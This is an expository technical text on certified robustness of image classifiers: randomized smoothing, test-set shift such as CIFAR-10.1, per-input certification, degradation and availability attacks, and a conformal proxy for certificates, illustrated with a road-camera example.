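Certified fractions can also drop without obvious changes like fog or cartoons, even on a new test set meant to reproduce the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Across a broad range of existing classifiers, accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet images.

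Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images, not to researchers overfitting to the old test sets through years of reuse. If overfitting were the cause, recent improvements should have largely disappeared on the new images. But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

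In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) certified the same smoothed network on all 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images and on the 2,021 images of CIFAR-10.1, the new test set that Recht and colleagues collected. They used noise of σ = 0.25 and estimated the vote from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the certified fraction was 39.17% on the original images and 23.95% on the new ones.

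Sampling error cannot explain this gap, since it accounts for only about two points either way on the smaller set. The original 10,000 images would have given a 95% lower bound of 38.4%. That bound may well be right for the population they came from, but it is more than 14 points too high for images collected by nearly the same procedure. After allowing for sampling error, the gap also shows that the two populations are at least 0.13 apart in total variation, so an assumed limit of 0.10 would have been wrong.

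The network was also less confident on the new images. Its confidence exceeded 90% on only 35.1% of their noisy copies, compared with 49.3% for the original images. Less decisive votes mean smaller certified radii, so an image can drop out of the certified fraction even if the prediction is still correct.

In a separate experiment, Khilji and colleagues certified CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected set. Ordinary smoothing certified 529 of the 2,000 images (26.5%) at the same radius. This percentage is also far below 39.17%, though they did not design the two experiments to be compared.

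### An attacker who chooses the image

An attacker can also shift the population by choosing which images the system receives. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who can pick the starting input from those who must work with a random one, and nearly all the papers they surveyed assume a random one. The robustness those papers measure is therefore an average over the population, not a worst-case guarantee. Population certified accuracy is also an average.

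"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images and waits for a mistake. The road camera's classifier mislabels 120 of its 1,000 test images, so an attacker who submits random images from the same population needs about eight attempts on average to find a mistake.

Networks trained for certification are often more exposed to this attack, because their training lowers ordinary accuracy. The table uses results from Mao and colleagues for MTL-IBP, one of the best training methods. The last column shows the share of inputs attackers would have to alter, within the radius, for the certified network to have the higher guaranteed accuracy. These figures hold if attackers start from random images and every attack on the ordinary network succeeds.

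| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, certified network | Certified fraction | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.74% | 93.90% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 64.41% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 51% |

In the last row, someone submitting unaltered photographs finds a mistake after about two attempts on the certified network and about eleven on the ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which lowers test accuracy should count as less secure unless there is evidence otherwise. Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees in a separate passage, arguing that security also depends on how easily attackers can find and repeat a mistake, and that designers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect attacks.

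Such weighing does not help against an attacker who chooses the image as well as the change. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware writers would start from a randomly drawn program, and someone who wants to fool a road camera can likewise wait until night. Within the test set, this attacker would pick from the 380 images that are not certified, and the attack is certain to succeed on at least 260 of them.

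For the same reason, the population average guarantees nothing here. If every image the camera receives comes from the uncertified 38% of the population, the total-variation shift is 0.62, and the guaranteed share is 62% − 62% = 0. The density-ratio bound also gives zero, because those images have become 1/0.38 times as common. If the attacker supplies only 5% of the images and the rest still come from the test population, the overall share is at least 0.95 × 62% = 58.9%, but the guaranteed share of the attacker's own images is still zero.

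## Certifying each new input as it arrives

Every bound on the population certified accuracy depends on which images the road camera will receive, and fog or an attacker can change that. The team can avoid much of this dependence by running the certifier on each image as it arrives. The camera returns a prediction only if the certifier issues a certificate of radius ε for that image. Otherwise, it abstains and passes the image on, for example to a human operator.

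### What a passed check proves

Mangal and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.4 that an input which passes this check "is not an adversarial example". Suppose the classifier labels an image from the camera "cyclist" and the image passes the check. Because the certifier is sound, the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε of the received one. If someone tampered with the original image but changed it by no more than ε, the original is within ε of the received image, since distance is the same in both directions, so the classifier would have labelled the original "cyclist" too.

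The proof works even though nobody has seen the original. It doesn't depend on what population the image comes from, so it holds at night, in fog, with a new lens and for images an attacker has picked. The 620 test certificates could not give such a guarantee for image number 1,001. But the proof guarantees only that tampering has not changed the answer, so the answer is right only if the classifier was right about the original.

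An attacker may be able to make a change but not its reverse. For example, if an attacker can add words to a text but not remove any, the original must be the received text with some words removed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* therefore defines the check over an "inverse ball", which contains every possible original of the received input.

### Speed and soundness in live use

A system that certifies each image as it arrives must keep up with its camera. Smoothing took 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019, so a camera taking one picture per second would need 110 processors. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing and most bounding methods too slow, and report that leading certifiers could take five minutes per image even on a small network. They recommend networks with a known limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Leino and colleagues point out that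 engineers can compute this limit before deployment, so certifying an image takes hardly longer than classifying it.

The theorem also fails if the certifier is unsound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier based on Leino and colleagues' design, with a formal proof that covers the code as well as the method in order to rule out programming errors.

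To reduce abstentions, a team might run several classifiers in order and use the first certified answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that this procedure is unsound even when each classifier's certifier is sound. Suppose an image has been tampered with, and the first classifier gets no certificate for the received version but the second gets one for "cyclist". The second classifier would also have labelled the original image "cyclist". But the first might have had a certificate for "pedestrian" on the original, and the system would then have answered "pedestrian". In that case, tampering has changed the system's answer even though every certificate is valid.

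### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate shows neither that a prediction is correct nor that the input is unaltered, and that adversarial examples can also have certificates. This is compatible with Theorem 5.4, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a picture of a cyclist lies a Euclidean distance of 0.4 from the boundary with "empty road", and an attacker moves it 0.9 straight across. The altered picture is 0.5 beyond the boundary and can have a valid certificate of radius 0.45 for "empty road". The certificate does not cover the original, which is 0.9 away. An attacker limited to moving the picture 0.45 would get it only 0.05 past the boundary, where no sound certifier could issue a certificate of radius 0.45.

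In Theorem 5.4, an adversarial example is an input changed by at most ε that gets a different label from its original. Cullen and colleagues use the term for any attacked input that gets the wrong label, however large the change. They accept that the prediction remains constant if every attacker is known to stay within ε. But they doubt whether a defender can know this, since a real attacker may make a larger change or rotate the image instead.

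Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with a fixed probability of 0.75. If the remaining 0.25 falls on a single other label and the noise is σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34. Theorem 5.4 always holds for this classifier because no tampering can change its answer, but the answer is usually wrong. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem but refutes the idea that a certificate indicates correctness. Mangal and colleagues invite that idea by introducing adversarial examples as inputs crafted to cause a mistake.

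The two papers also disagree about which result of the check is informative. Cullen and colleagues argue that a practitioner can reliably act only on a missing certificate, whereas Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check guarantees nothing. Mangal and colleagues are right about attackers who stay within ε, because a pass proves that the answer is unchanged, while a failure may only mean that the proof method was too coarse. Without a limit on the attacker, neither result proves anything about tampering, though abstaining after a failure is still sensible.

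Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, by showing where no adversarial example can exist. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Certificates as a filter for mistakes

A certificate does not prove an answer correct, but correct answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, tested certificates as a filter for predictions on German traffic signs. They trained four small networks on ten kinds of sign and certified whatever label each network predicted, as a deployed system would have to.

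In the main example, requiring a certificate reduced the share of signs answered correctly from about 90% to 80%, and the share answered incorrectly from 8% to 2%. This requirement removed about 75% of the incorrect answers and 11% of the correct ones. About 98% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 92% before.

Such good results required very small radii. For one network, a radius of about 0.003 left 75% of signs with a correct answer and 1% with a wrong one. That radius is less than one brightness step out of 255, so the filter catches mistakes but offers almost no protection against attacks. At the team's larger radius, the road camera's certifier also catches mistakes, removing 75% of them (90 of 120), but it removes 30% of the correct answers (260 of 880).

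The filter gets worse when the images change. The last column below shows how often a randomly chosen correctly classified sign has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen misclassified one. At 50%, the radius would be useless for telling them apart. Franco and colleagues trained the network to withstand attacks.

| Test signs | Accuracy | Correct answer has the larger radius |
|---|---|---|
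| Unaltered | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Rescaled | 38.6% | 54.4% |

On the rescaled signs, where the network makes the most mistakes, the certificates hardly help to find them.

### Certificates far from the training data

Franco and colleagues also prove that for ReLU networks, the type used in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, inputs far enough from the training data almost always get certificates. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. If you multiply an input by ever larger factors, it eventually stays in one region, where each label's score changes at a constant rate. The label with the fastest-growing score gains an ever larger lead, which eventually becomes large enough for a certificate of any given radius.

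Franco and colleagues concede that real images cannot go that far, because their pixel values have a fixed range. They therefore also took networks trained on traffic signs and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. For three networks, a random sign had a larger certified radius than a random photograph only 55% to 60% of the time. A fourth had also been trained on images other than traffic signs so that it would recognise unfamiliar inputs, and for it the sign had the larger radius only 19% of the time. At the radius where 95% of the signs had certificates, 99.3% of the photographs did too.

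A simple test of the fourth network's confidence separated signs from photographs almost perfectly. Franco and colleagues therefore recommend combining certificates with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

A high certification rate in use is thus no evidence that the camera's images still resemble the test images. If mud covers the lens, the system might label almost every image "empty road" and certify the label. A change in the rate is still a useful warning, and the team can monitor it without labelling the new images. If the population has not changed, the rate in the next 1,000 independent images should be within about four points of the test set's 65%, 19 times out of 20. But the rate can stay steady even if the population has changed.

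### What the test set still predicts

Even when each image is certified as it arrives, the team still needs the test set to estimate in advance how often the camera will answer and how accurate its answers will be. These estimates rely on the same sampling assumptions as before. Of the 1,000 test images, 650 were certified, and 620 of those were predicted correctly, so the camera should answer on about 65% of images and be right in 95.4% of its answers. The exact one-sided 95% lower bounds are 62.4% and 93.8%.

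These forecasts are accurate only to the extent that the new images resemble the test set. Suppose 10 of the 30 certified mistakes were on night images, and the camera answers on 30 of every 100 night images and gets 10 of those 30 wrong. If half of the new images are taken at night, it will answer on 49% of all new images, and 88% of its answers will be right. Every certificate remains valid, but the camera answers less often and less accurately than it did on the test set.

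The 95.4% no longer applies under attack, even if the original images come from the test population. The classifier mislabels 90 test images that have no certificate, so the camera would abstain on them. But an attacker may be able to move such an image further from the decision boundary, so that it gets a certificate for the same wrong label.

Theorem 5.4 limits this damage. If an attacker changes an input by no more than ε and its true label stays the same, the classifier can give a wrong answer only if it already mislabels the original. The rate of wrong answers therefore cannot exceed the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs, which was 12% on the test set and has a 95% upper bound of 13.8% in the population.

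### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who cannot change a certified system's answer may still be able to stop it from answering. In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022), Leino, Zhang and colleagues used changes within ε to make certified systems reject inputs they could have classified correctly. They argue that every defence based on checking local robustness has this weakness, even with a complete certifier.

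The camera is guaranteed to answer only if its classifier is robust within 2ε of the original image. An attacker can move the original by up to ε, and the certifier then checks every image within ε of the altered one, so any image within 2ε of the original may be checked. If the classifier gives one of those images a different label, the attacker can send the image halfway between it and the original. This midpoint is within ε of both, so the ε-ball around it contains two labels and no sound certifier can certify it.

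A sound certifier can therefore certify every altered image only if the classifier is robust within 2ε of the original. If the certifier is also complete and has no time limit, this robustness is enough, because the ball around each altered image lies inside the larger ball around the original. An incomplete certifier could still fail to certify an altered image, even if it certified the original at radius 2ε.

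| Certifier | Does a 2ε certificate for the original guarantee an answer under attack? |
|---|---|
| Complete, no time limit | Yes |
| Known limit on how fast scores change | Yes, because a change of ε uses up at most half of the required margin |
| Smoothing with exact probabilities | Yes, because a change of ε reduces the radius by at most ε |
| Smoothing with a finite sample | Usually, but an unlucky sample can cause an abstention if the radius is only just 2ε |
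| Simple interval bounds, ℓ∞ distance | Yes, because a smaller box never gives looser bounds |
| CROWN, which uses linear bounds | Not always |

The exception follows from a result in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). CROWN, a widely used certifier, can compute looser bounds for a smaller box than for a larger one that contains it. But the paper also describes a coarser method whose bounds always tighten as the box shrinks and are never tighter than CROWN's. If this method certifies the original at 2ε, CROWN will certify every altered version at ε.

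On CIFAR-10, requiring the extra distance lowers the certified fraction of LipNeXt, a network with a known limit of this kind, from 73.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 to 58.8% at twice that radius. The network's accuracy is 85.0%. The table compares two ways of using it when an attacker can change every test image by up to 36/255.

| Use of the network | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
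| Always answer | at least 73.2% | at most 26.8% |
| Answer only with a certificate | at least 58.8% | at most 15.0% |

Abstaining lowers the largest possible share of wrong answers, but it also lowers the guaranteed share of correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

The fallback also needs enough capacity. On ordinary days, the road camera would refer about 350 images in 1,000 to its operator, but an attack could raise that number sharply. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that someone who interferes with training can plant a trigger that makes certification fail on almost any input. The paper calls for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. For the certifiers marked "yes" in the table, the share of images with a 2ε certificate provides such a guarantee for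 changes of up to ε. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger trigger, such as a visible sticker.

If abstaining under attack counts as success, the factor of two helps the defender. An attacker who changes any of the 620 correct and certified test images by up to 2ε can force an abstention but not a wrong answer, because global robustness guarantees that two certified images up to 2ε apart have the same label.

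*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any system that correctly answers or rejects altered inputs up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that answers correctly up to ε/2, and vice versa. The conversion may take an impractical amount of computation, but it is a useful check on published claims. For 12 of 14 defences that detect attacks, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

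### Approval without a proof

To make smoothing fast enough for live use, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the certificate with a proxy that needs only one noisy copy of each image. The proxy approves an image if the classifier's score for the predicted label on that copy exceeds a threshold λ. Approval doesn't prove that the individual image is robust, but the paper chooses λ to limit how often the proxy wrongly approves an image.

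They first run the full certifier once on n unlabelled calibration images. They then choose the smallest λ for which

(1 + A) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where A is the number of calibration images that the proxy approves but the certifier does not. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new image is another such case. Counting only uncertified images is safe because no change within the radius r can alter the prediction for a certified one. The right-hand side is lower than the permitted error rate α because an attacker can make approval more likely by moving the image. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, it is 2.7%, so the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified images out of 500.

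This is a conformal method, so it sets a threshold from a calibration sample and assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image, before any tampering, are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but a calibration set from June and a new image from December probably do not.

This guarantees that, for any changes within r, the probability that the proxy approves an image whose label has changed is at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets, new images and the random noise. The table shows the share of ImageNet images each method approves for a standard network with σ = 0.5. The last column uses the rule above with 500 calibration images, the largest number the researchers tested.

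| Euclidean radius | Full certifier | Proxy | Uncertified approvals allowed in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 7 |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | no result | rule cannot be met |

At radius 0.75, the added 1 alone exceeds the limit, so the team would need about 1,200 calibration images before the proxy could approve any input.

At radius 0.14, the full certificate takes 1,950 passes through the network and the proxy takes one. Both methods need another 50 passes to choose the label, so the proxy reduces the total from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. The researchers also tried running the full certifier on images the proxy rejected. This combination approved 72.35% of images but needed 829 passes on average. It approved more than the full certifier alone because the proxy approved some images, 2.29% of the total, that the full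 certifier did not certify.

The 5% limit is a share of all images, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved images could have a changed label. The errors may also be concentrated in one group. If a road camera takes a tenth of its pictures at night, the guarantee would allow the proxy to falsely approve half of the night images, provided it made no false approvals by day.

The proxy's guarantee therefore depends on a population of inputs, which certifying each input avoids. The guarantee can fail when the weather changes or when an attacker chooses which images to submit. The researchers suggest the proxy for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certifier.
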